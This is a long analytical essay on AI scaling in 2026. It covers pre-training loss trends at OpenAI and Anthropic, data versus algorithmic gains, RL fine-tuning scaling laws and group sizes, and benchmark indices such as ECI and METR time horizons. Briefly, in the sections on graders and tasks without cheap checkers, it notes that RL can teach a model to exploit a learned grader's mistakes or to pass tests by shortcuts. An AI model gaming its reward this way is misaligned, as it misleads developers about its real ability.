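| Best released model, late 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.761 | Fable 5.2, 0.237 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 0.225 |
| Fall from the first row to the last | 19% | 19% |

The percentages match partly by luck. The two texts have different irreducible losses, so equal percentages need not mean equal progress. Anthropic had made more than half of its improvement by April 2026, with Mythos Preview, while OpenAI had made about a sixth of its own with GPT-4.5. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, scored about the same as GPT-4.5. The two companies seem to have improved by similar amounts since mid-2024, with OpenAI making most of its improvement in a few months.

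Techkoll reports that, according to METR, this loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026 in Anthropic's data, but the change is less clear than in OpenAI's. METR thinks this may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

A rough calculation gives the same result. The loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then about twice as fast, by 0.043 a year, from Mythos Preview to the unreleased November model. This comparison overstates the recent rate, because a company usually has a model for some time before releasing it, so an unreleased model gets an earlier date than it would as a product. Between Mythos Preview and Opus 5.5, both of which Anthropic released, the loss fell by only 0.017 a year. Anthropic's curve is therefore good evidence that pre-training is still improving, but only weak evidence that the improvement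 has sped up.

### Why OpenAI's curve bent

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI was catching up. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By gw's account, it was common knowledge that OpenAI had spent those two years failing to scale up pre-training. During that time its researchers kept finding ordinary improvements, and the company kept acquiring chips. When it finally solved its problems with large runs, it could apply all the improvements together and then use the spare computing power for a series of bigger models. Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra came five to six months apart, by gw's estimate, while outsiders think the largest training runs take three to four months, so there was time for this.

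gw does not claim that this is definitely what happened, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat, and criticizes METR for leaving it out. The criticism seems fair. If OpenAI had improved steadily from GPT-4o in May 2024 to GPT-6.2 Astra, its loss would have fallen by about 0.057 a year, with no bend at all. Catching up also explains why Anthropic, whose loss kept falling through much of the same period, has a much weaker bend.

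Extra compute must have helped, but it cannot explain the whole fall in loss. GPT-4.5 had about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, and its loss was only 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's. If each further tenfold increase had reduced loss by the same amount, getting from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra would have taken about four of them, or 10,000 times the compute. The comparison is crude, since GPT-4o is a different model from GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 may have been an unusually inefficient run. But no company has anywhere near that much compute, so OpenAI must have learned to get much more from each FLOP.

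Some of that learning may have come from AI itself. In a study of Anthropic, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of about 1.3 to 3 times (discussed in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. If the same was true at OpenAI, AI's contribution could explain part of the steep line, but probably not its start. If a large run takes three or four months, OpenAI must have settled the recipe for a March 2026 model by about the end of 2025, when METR's estimated speed-up had barely begun.

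The bend could also be a measurement artifact, as Ord suspects. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and mentions two weaknesses in the data. One is a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, while GPT-4o used o200k, whose vocabulary is about twice as large. A larger vocabulary usually covers the same text in fewer, longer tokens, and each longer token is harder to guess. Suppose the negative logs for a passage add up to 900 under both tokenizers. If cl100k splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and o200k into 950, the loss is 0.90 with cl100k and 0.947 with o200k, even though the model predicts the passage equally well.

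If OpenAI did not correct for this, its chart understates the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the early line is too flat. But the change came in 2024 and could not have bent the curve in 2026. Even if the true early slope were twice as steep, at 0.044 a year, the later slope would still be three and a half times that.

The held-out set is also small, as OpenAI admits. This makes each model's loss less certain but affects the differences between models less, because every model is tested on the same hard passages.

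A change in the training data is a more serious worry. The test consists entirely of code, and Raschka cites choosing how much code to include in the training mix as an example of the unglamorous work that may still improve pre-training. A model trained on a larger share of code, or on code more like OpenAI's, would have a lower loss on this test even if it were no better at predicting anything else. OpenAI sells coding agents, so it had good reason to shift its data in that direction. A second curve, measured on medical papers or novels, would show whether the improvement was general. ECI has no break to match the one in OpenAI's loss, which fits this explanation, but loss and ability can also diverge for other reasons.

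Catching up is the best explanation of why the bend was so sudden, though more compute and better data probably added to it. If so, OpenAI's loss should fall more slowly once the company has used up its backlog of improvements, whereas if AI help is the main cause, loss should keep falling quickly at both companies. The next year may not show which explanation is right. Anthropic has delayed pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, as 机器之心 reports, and the limits Pachocki proposes would deliberately slow pre-training. If loss falls more slowly in 2027, the cause could therefore be a decision rather than a technical limit.

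The 2026 report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that publishes an expert assessment every five years, judged that scaling was reaching its limits. If this refers to pre-training loss, it is hard to reconcile with the two companies' curves, which both reached their lowest point in November. The claim is easier to defend if scaling means only making the training run bigger. Neither curve shows how much of the company's progress came from increased size alone.

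### Better data and better models

A company can improve pre-training without extra compute mainly by using better data or by improving the network and the training method. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to find out which had mattered more.

The researchers took one published model recipe and one public dataset from each year from 2019 to 2025. A recipe specifies things such as the network's design, its starting values and the algorithm that adjusts its parameters. They then trained combinations of recipes and datasets at several sizes, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, so that they could test old recipes on new data and new recipes on old data.

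The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, had about 9 billion tokens and consisted of web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. Newer datasets such as UltraFineWeb start from scrapes of the whole internet and are filtered with much better methods, such as a small model trained to predict which pages will improve a language model.

Patel and Han could not compare their models by loss on one fixed text, because the training data varied. A model whose training data resembled the text would have had an unfair advantage, a problem that may also affect OpenAI's chart. Patel and Han instead used ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. These scores are noisier than loss, so they repeated runs with different random starting points.

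The results are given as gains in compute efficiency, where a gain of 12 means that a model can reach the same score with a twelfth of the compute. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of improvements in data brought a gain of 12.0, and six years of improvements in recipes brought 3.7.

The improvements in data and recipes were mostly independent, and adding their effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. If the efficiency gains multiply, they come to a factor of 44 over six years, or about 1.9 a year, with data contributing a factor of about 1.5 a year and recipes about 1.2. On these figures, a developer that never increased its compute budget would still have made steady progress using publicly known methods.

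The experiment was very small, however. Even GPT-3 used about 30,000 times as much compute as the largest of these runs. Patel and Han give good reasons to think the balance differs at the frontier. A small model has little room for knowledge, so the choice of training data matters a lot, while a large model can take in a lot of mediocre text and still learn what is useful.

Strict filtering can even harm frontier models, which companies train on up to 100 times as much text, relative to model size, as the Chinchilla ratio recommends. A company that kept only the best pages would have to repeat them dozens of times, which works less well than using more text of lower average quality.

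Better recipes probably matter more in large runs than the factor of 3.7 suggests. As networks and clusters grow, training tends to break down. The corrections to the parameters can explode or shrink to nothing, chips run out of memory, and a run can become too slow to finish. Much research on network design has aimed to solve these problems. FlashAttention, for instance, computes one part of the network while moving far less data in and out of a chip's memory. Small runs seldom have these problems, so an experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP measures almost none of the benefit of solving them.

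The result still casts some doubt on the weaker claim. If better data has been the main source of progress, pre-training could slow once there is little new text left and companies have filtered what they have. Synthetic data, which is text that models write to train other models, might make up for the shortage. Patel and Han did not test it, but say they have no particular reason to expect it to fail. The recent losses are mildly reassuring because both companies were still making rapid progress in late 2026, long after Orion prompted worries about running out of text.

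### How much compute Claude took

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish announced that most of the Claude models the company had released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that these include some that advanced the frontier, and that some took much less. McCandlish attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms.

According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure covers RL as well as pre-training. That makes it surprisingly low. Epoch AI has estimated GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If GPT-4.5 used ten times as much, it took about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than twice as much as most of the 2026 Claude models, which are far more capable.

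"Most" leaves room for exceptions, though. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that the statement is consistent with the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5 too, having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Those models have the lowest losses on Anthropic's curve, so although the disclosure shows that a company can build very good models without enormous runs, it doesn't show that Anthropic reached a loss of 0.237 that way.

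According to 机器之心, Kaplan concludes from Anthropic's experience that, because algorithms have improved so quickly, total training compute is now a much worse guide to a model's ability than its loss is. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP, even if it put no limit on the pace of its research. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and RL.

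Anthropic has some interest in saying this, because it believes that it trains models more efficiently than its competitors and the disclosure advertises that. But Anthropic also supports a policy that would be inconvenient for it. Several US laws use 10²⁶ FLOP as a threshold for regulating models, and Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for a threshold of 10²⁵. According to IT之家, McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

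### Algorithms that need scale

Many algorithmic improvements help more in large training runs than in small ones. This makes it hard to separate the contribution of algorithms from that of scale, or to conclude that algorithms have replaced scale as the source of progress.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with the mixture of experts, a design that divides parts of a network into many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. Using invented numbers, Davidson supposes that this design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Researchers who tried it only at the smaller size might not think it worth adopting. If they adopted it anyway and their company scaled up to 10²⁵ FLOP, they would record a fourfold gain from an algorithm, although most of that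 gain would depend on the extra compute.

The way companies calculate efficiency can hide this. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The company can use scaling laws for its 2025 algorithms to estimate how much compute those algorithms would have needed to match each model's performance.

| Algorithms | Compute used | Compute the 2025 algorithms would need |
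|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁵ |
| 2026 | 1 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 2026 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 10 × 10²⁵ |

In the last row, the new algorithms did with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP what the old ones would have needed 10²⁶ to do, which makes them 3.3 times as efficient. But the gain is only 2.5 times in the middle row, where the company would have been if it had not increased its compute.

Both methods give a tenfold overall improvement, measured in compute for the 2025 algorithms. In the first, algorithms account for a factor of 3.3 and compute for 3. In the second, algorithms account for 2.5 and the move to a larger run for 4, because the new algorithms make especially good use of extra compute. Both calculations are correct, so there is no single answer to how much of the progress came from scaling.

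Davidson guesses that the rumors of tenfold yearly efficiency gains at AI companies rest on the first method, but thinks the resulting bias is small. Companies probably measure their progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time. Comparing 2020 with 2026 in one step would produce a much larger bias. Patel and Han's experiment has the opposite bias when used to estimate progress at the frontier, because an improvement that only helps at 10²⁵ FLOP is nearly undetectable at 10¹⁹.

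"Scaling" can therefore mean that each new model takes a much larger training run than the last, or that companies use more and more computation on the whole process, including the thousands of experiments that lead to a better recipe. The two no longer occur together. Anthropic's disclosure is hard to reconcile with the first meaning but not with the second. The weaker claim requires only the second meaning, since it counts better data and more efficient networks as part of the recipe.

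But the size of the largest runs still matters, even if Kaplan is right that 10²⁶ FLOP could be enough to stay at the frontier. The algorithms researchers have already found become more valuable as runs grow. If runs stopped growing at that size, researchers would still find better algorithms, but efficiency would probably improve more slowly.

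## How reinforcement-learning fine-tuning scales

Pre-training uses existing text, but RL fine-tuning trains the model on its own attempts at problems. How much a given amount of compute improves the model therefore depends on how hard the problems are for that model and how many attempts it makes at each.

### One training step

Many published reinforcement-learning methods are variants of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For example, a model might make eight attempts at a competition mathematics problem with a known numerical answer. The attempts differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. A program then scores each attempt 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.

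Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The group's average reward is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above it and each failure is 0.25 below. GRPO divides these differences by the group's standard deviation, 0.433, which gives each success an "advantage" of +1.73 and each failure one of −0.58. The training software adjusts the parameters to make every token of the successful attempts more likely and every token of the failed ones less likely, in proportion to the advantage. A cap limits how far one step can move the model.

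If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, each attempt's reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. The problem then contributes nothing to the update, although the developer has spent compute on eight attempts. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability that a group of n attempts contains both successes and failures is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Success rate per attempt | Useful groups of 8 | Useful groups of 64 | Useful groups of 512 |
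|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 90% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% | 40% |

An essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast website makes a similar point in terms of information. A pass-or-fail result carries the most information, one bit, when the model has a 50% chance of passing. It carries 0.81 bits at a success rate of 25% and 0.08 bits at 1%. RL therefore needs a base model that already succeeds sometimes, and harder problems as the model improves.

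### The S-curve

Until late 2025, RL on language models had no counterpart to the Chinchilla formula. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) set out to provide one in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. (A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour.) In most experiments, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems, typically using 48 problems per step with 16 attempts at each. Every 100 steps, they measured the model's pass rate on 1,000 problems kept out of training.

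They began by changing one design choice at a time in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. They combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, tested it by undoing one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, and finally ran it for 100,000. The pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after C GPU-hours and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never reaches. C_mid is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain. B, the steepness, sets how sharply the pass rate climbs around the midpoint.

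For the longest run, the fitted ceiling was a pass rate of 64.5%, the midpoint 10,909 GPU-hours and the steepness 1.70. If the model started with a pass rate of 30%, it could gain at most 34.5 points. After 25,000 GPU-hours, C_mid/C is 0.436, which becomes 0.244 when raised to the power 1.70. The model has then made 1/(1 + 0.244) = 0.804, or about 80%, of its possible gain, and its pass rate is 57.7%.

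| GPU-hours | Pass rate | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 6,250 | 39.6% | |
| 12,500 | 49.2% | 9.6 points |
| 25,000 | 57.7% | 8.5 points |
| 50,000 | 62.1% | 4.4 points |
| 100,000 | 63.7% | 1.6 points |
| 200,000 | 64.3% | 0.5 points |

Early training predicted later results well. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run, and the second half of the run closely followed the extended curve, leveling off near 65%. In the 16,000-hour runs, the first half also predicted the second. A power law, the usual choice for pre-training, did much worse, putting the ceiling at 100% when fitted to the same 50,000 hours.

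These extrapolations are short, though. Most covered a doubling of compute, and the longest, for a larger model called Llama-4 Scout, covered not quite a tripling. The runs were also small by the standards of leading companies. DeepSeek had already spent 100,000 GPU-hours, on older chips, on RL for its R1-Zero model, which was only 3.75% of the model's pre-training compute.

The ceiling is specific to one model, one set of problems and one training recipe, and developers can raise it. In one early test, doing the network's final calculation at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Increasing the limit on each attempt from 14,000 tokens to about 32,000 raised it from 0.610 to 0.645. Llama-4 Scout had a ceiling of 0.710 and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. Many other choices mainly changed how quickly a run approached its ceiling.

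A developer who relies on short trials can therefore pick the wrong recipe. If both versions start at 30%, the fitted curves put the long-attempt version at 36% and the standard one at 54% after 5,000 GPU-hours. After 50,000 GPU-hours, the long-attempt version leads by 63% to 61%. Similarly, a flat RL curve is little evidence against the weaker claim, because the developer may only need a better base model, new problems or longer attempts.

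### The straight-line alternative

Several 2026 papers use a simpler law, in which every tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same number of points:

R(C) = R_ref + b × log₁₀(C/C_ref)

Here R_ref is the score at some reference amount of compute, C_ref, and b is the gain per tenfold increase in compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula because most of its runs stopped long before leveling off, and a ceiling can't be estimated from a run that comes nowhere near it. The straight line approximates the middle of the S-curve well but has no upper limit. In the worked case, a line through the points at 12,500 and 25,000 GPU-hours would predict 75% at 100,000, where the S-curve gives 64%, and more than 100% by 800,000.

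Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the two laws. They fitted both to the first 200 steps of two training runs, then continued the runs to step 350, which took nearly twice the compute. The laws were almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code flattened as the S-curve predicted. Predictions were reliable for mathematics benchmarks and for average scores up to about twice the fitted compute, but much less reliable for coding and planning.

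Longer extrapolations are possible in some settings. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents that were not language models on two video games that generate new levels automatically. Raw game scores did not extrapolate well, so the researchers compared pairs of agents on the same levels, counted the higher score as a win, and rated the agents by Elo, the system used in chess. Each tenfold increase in compute raised Elo by about 224 points in one game and 241 in the other, enough for the agent trained with more compute to win nearly 80% of comparisons. This trend held at 10 and even 100 times the compute of the smaller experiments.

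The choice of measure probably explains some of that success, since Elo has no maximum. The endless supply of new levels may also have helped, whereas ScaleRL trained on the same problems many times. But Zheng and colleagues doubt that every RL environment has a scaling law. In one of their games, the best model size at first shrank as compute grew.

Shen and colleagues studied how pre-training affects RL in chess, where they could control every stage of training. They pre-trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then used RL to teach them to solve chess puzzles. A model's pre-training loss was a good predictor of its score after a given amount of RL. More pre-training also made the RL line steeper, with b rising roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pre-training tokens. A language model with 1 billion parameters, pre-trained on mathematical text,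 showed the same pattern.

Pre-training and RL therefore complement each other. For the smallest model examined closely, which had 20 million parameters, the best share of the total budget to spend on RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. If the same holds for frontier models, recent falls in pre-training loss should have made each unit of RL compute more valuable.

### Dividing the attempts

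A developer also has to decide how to divide the attempts. With 32 problems per training step, about a million attempts are enough for 4,096 steps with 8 attempts at each problem, or 64 steps with 512 attempts at each. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours to compare such divisions on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

Small groups of attempts brought quick gains that soon flattened, and larger groups overtook them as the budget grew. On problems that the base model solved 30% to 60% of the time, groups of 512 were best at the largest budgets, and larger groups, up to 2,048, brought no further benefit. Within a moderate range, the number of problems per step mattered much less than group size.

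The best group size was smaller for hard problems, which the base model solved at most about 6% of the time, even though the table of useful groups suggests that such problems need the largest groups. Very large groups used much of the budget on problems that the model never solved, while smaller ones allowed more updates on problems it could solve.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues think large groups of attempts help partly because an update that improves the model on one problem can make it worse at another, and larger groups spread the progress more evenly. Khatri and colleagues had found that group size made little difference, but they tried only 8 to 32 attempts and kept the total number of attempts per step fixed.

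The number of training problems also limited the gains. With 6,000 problems, performance kept improving up to groups of 512. With 500, groups of 256 were best, and groups of 512 made the model overfit, getting better at the training problems but worse at new ones. So a company that multiplies its RL compute also needs many more problems.

### Ord's case against RL scaling

Ord gives two related arguments that RL cannot keep growing for long as it did in 2024 and 2025. The first, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), is about information. He estimates that each token late in pre-training still gives the model up to about 3 bits of information. A pass-or-fail task gives at most 1 bit per attempt, however long the attempt is. A hard mathematics problem might take 10,000 tokens and a long software task a million, so pre-training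 offers between 30,000 and 3 million times as much information per token.

Ord notes that these are upper limits, that graders can award partial credit, and that some bits are worth more than others. Whether a program works, for example, matters far more than the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay adds that RL can teach a model to correct its own mistakes, which written solutions seldom show. DeepSeek turned a base model into a reasoning model, R1-Zero, with less than 4% extra compute, which is a good reason not to rely too heavily on counting bits.

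Ord's other argument in *How Well Does RL Scale?* uses OpenAI's chart for o1, the company's first reasoning model. Using 100 times more inference compute raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. He concludes that RL needs 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. In a later chart covering o1 and o3, the score rose from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute, which roughly fits his conclusion.

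Companies could afford this because they started with so little RL. If RL compute equals 1% of pre-training compute, increasing it tenfold raises the total bill from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training. Once RL costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the cost of pre-training, which makes the bill 5.5 times as large. Ord estimated in October 2025 that RL compute had already grown about a millionfold, and that a gain the size of the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take another millionfold increase, which nobody can afford. He expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase.

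Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that longer reasoning is often a cheaper way than more RL to improve on tasks a model can already do. But it argues that the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is weak, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis and the slopes are estimated from a few points. The slope also depends on the RL method, and ScaleRL's was more than twice GRPO's on comparable tests. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the budget. Better and more varied training tasks have probably steepened the curve since.

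Ord's arithmetic about cost holds whatever the exact slope, because no company can repeat a millionfold increase. His wider conclusion, that companies might have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, has weaker support. It assumed that pre-training had stalled, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since published losses that contradict this. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models also took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including RL, so their improvement did not depend on the very large RL runs that Ord had ruled out.

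### New abilities or existing ones

In 2025, Yue and colleagues reported that RL mostly makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already produce. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. RL models did better with one attempt, but the base models matched or overtook them when given many attempts.

RL can raise a model's average success rate on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 1%, and RL changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average for a single attempt rises from 25.5% to 45%. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the RL model can solve only the first.

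ProRL, a project from the same year, suggested the opposite. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mix of reasoning tasks. According to Khatri and colleagues, this longer training uncovered solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that RL on mathematics usually improved their models' mathematics results with one attempt per problem but worsened them with 1,024. But on BoxNet, a task that the base model Qwen3-14B rarely solved, RL raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. RL tended to increase coverage where the base model had started out weak.

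They also compared the strategies that the Qwen model used before and after RL, taking 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the RL model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to that question. These strategies may not have been new, because a strategy that the base model uses in 2% of its answers has a 72% chance of not appearing in a sample of 16.

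Researchers can study RL's effects more closely in chess because an engine can evaluate every move. Shen and colleagues found that on easy puzzles, RL mainly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent, but it also reinforced some wrong ones.

The dispute matters less for practical work than it may seem. A solution that appears once in 1,000 attempts is useful only to someone who can recognize it among the 999 failures, so making it common is a real gain in capability. The loss of variety is a bigger problem for the stronger claim, because research often depends on trying an approach that usually fails.

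### Better training environments

An RL environment consists of a task, the setting the model works in and a way to grade its work, such as a code repository with a bug and a set of hidden tests. Some people argued in 2025 that companies had scaled up RL with poor environments, and that capabilities would jump once they had good ones.

Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) replies that better environments are already part of the trend. Companies had been acquiring them, and this probably produced a good deal of the progress between late 2024 and the post's publication. A steady trend is the sum of many advances that each feel enormous to the people working on them, and it would slow down without new ones. Good environments should therefore keep progress going without making it much faster.

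The post predicts that companies will spend heavily. Training on one hard software task might take 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each, or $10 to $1,000 in total, and spending a similar amount on building the task would be reasonable. A budget of $1 billion would buy 10 million environments at $100 each, or 100,000 at $10,000 each.

A stronger argument for a jump is that AI systems could start building their own environments. Redwood Research agreed that this could speed up progress, but expected the effect to grow gradually, because models would help people build environments long before they could build them alone. Progress has since sped up more than Redwood expected by default, if METR is right that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before. METR attributes most of that speedup to AI's help with research in general, so it is unclear how much environments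 contributed.

### Tasks without a cheap checker

All of these results rely on tasks that a program can grade at almost no cost. No program can do the same for a research plan, or determine whether code will be easy to maintain. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay gives this as the reason current models can excel in programming contests and still leave obvious bugs in a large project. A test suite gives a shortcut that happens to pass the same reward as a sound general method.

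Another model can do the grading, judging either the final answer or, as a "process reward model", the steps of reasoning. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) points out that such graders give more detailed feedback but use compute of their own. If grading an attempt takes as much compute as making it, a fixed compute budget allows half as many attempts. A learned grader also makes mistakes, which RL can teach a model to exploit. DeepSeek had difficulty getting process rewards to work for R1.

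OpenAI was rumored to have made a large advance in verification before its model reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where answers are written proofs. Redwood Research guessed that the advance was real and might help with qualities such as clean code, but that it was worth less than three months of progress in software engineering. Google DeepMind did about as well at the Olympiad, probably without the advance.

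The other hope is that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks. Ord doubts this because earlier RL systems were so narrow. DeepMind found that training an agent on one Atari game usually made it harder for the agent to learn another. But language models start RL with much broader abilities, and the BoxNet gain came from a model whose RL had been entirely on mathematics.

Such transfer is unreliable, however. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but not its performance on every other task. Narrow training can do damage even within one subject. In the *IsoCompute Playbook* experiments, a model trained only on very hard mathematics problems became much worse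 at easy ones, and mixing in easier problems largely prevented this.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues attribute the mixed results to the strategies that training rewards. If mathematics problems teach a model to look for a neat analytic solution, it will do better on other tasks that have one and worse on tasks that require checking every case. If they are right, a company can improve a skill that is hard to grade by training its model on gradable tasks that need the same strategies. Such tasks are easier to find for debugging an experiment than for deciding which experiment is worth running.

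## How pre-training loss relates to measured capability

Lower loss and more RL matter to users only if they make models better at useful work. To check this, researchers need a measure of ability that can compare models released over several years. No single benchmark can do this, because tests that were hard for GPT-4 are too easy for 2026 models, which need tests on which GPT-4 would score close to zero. Epoch AI and METR have tried different ways to solve this problem.

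### How ECI combines benchmarks

ECI relies on item response theory, a method that test designers use to compare people who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a mathematics index that works on the same principle:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a, the discrimination, sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. In ECI, whole benchmarks take the place of questions. Software searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. ECI can compare an old model with a new one even if they share no benchmarks, as long as some models in between have scores on benchmarks from both periods.

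Epoch AI then rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Two hypothetical benchmarks, both with a discrimination of 0.15 per point, illustrate what an ECI score means.

| Model's ECI | Easy benchmark (difficulty 125) | Hard benchmark (difficulty 160) |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 68% | 1% |
| 140 | 90% | 5% |
| 150 | 98% | 18% |
| 160 | 99% | 50% |

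Raising ECI from 130 to 140 adds more than 20 percentage points on the easy benchmark and about 4 on the hard one. Raising it from 150 to 160 adds hardly anything on the easy benchmark and 32 percentage points on the hard one. In both cases, each point of ECI multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.16. By Epoch AI's estimate, the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. At the later rate, a one-point gain takes about three and a half weeks.

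The ranking of models is more trustworthy than the gaps between their scores, which depend on the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI chose. Another curve could give the same ranking with different gaps, so a claim that one model is better than another is safer than a claim that progress has doubled. Scores near the top are also uncertain, because few benchmarks are still hard enough to separate the best models. For example, Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, a score of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4.

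A bigger weakness is that the benchmarks mainly test programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and RL works best. Epoch AI found that progress on three such measures (ECI, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index) sped up when reasoning models arrived. These models brought a one-off jump in scores and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Progress did not speed up on a fourth index, based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not focused on working under such limits, but warns that WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect.

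Anthropic's internal version, AECI, includes models that the public cannot use. According to 机器之心, Opus 5.5 scores 177.4, Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and the unreleased model from November 2026 scores 186.3. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, but Anthropic tested it in its public configuration and Claude in the best internal one, so a three-point gap between the two companies' models is little evidence of a difference in capability.

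### METR's time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR times people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, runs each model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a five-hour horizon may finish a task in minutes, because the five hours refers to how long people take.

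*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the longest measured time horizon in early 2026 was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019. Cotra, who works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Taken literally, that is a doubling every two months. But the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the data were consistent with almost no progress and with far more than anyone expected.

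Cotra gives several reasons for the wide interval. METR had far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and for many of the long ones it had estimated how long people would take instead of timing them. Opus 4.6 could also do most of the tasks, and it is hard to tell where a model's limit is when it rarely fails. In February, METR (2026) reported that the tasks used to estimate the original horizons had mostly taken people eight hours or less.

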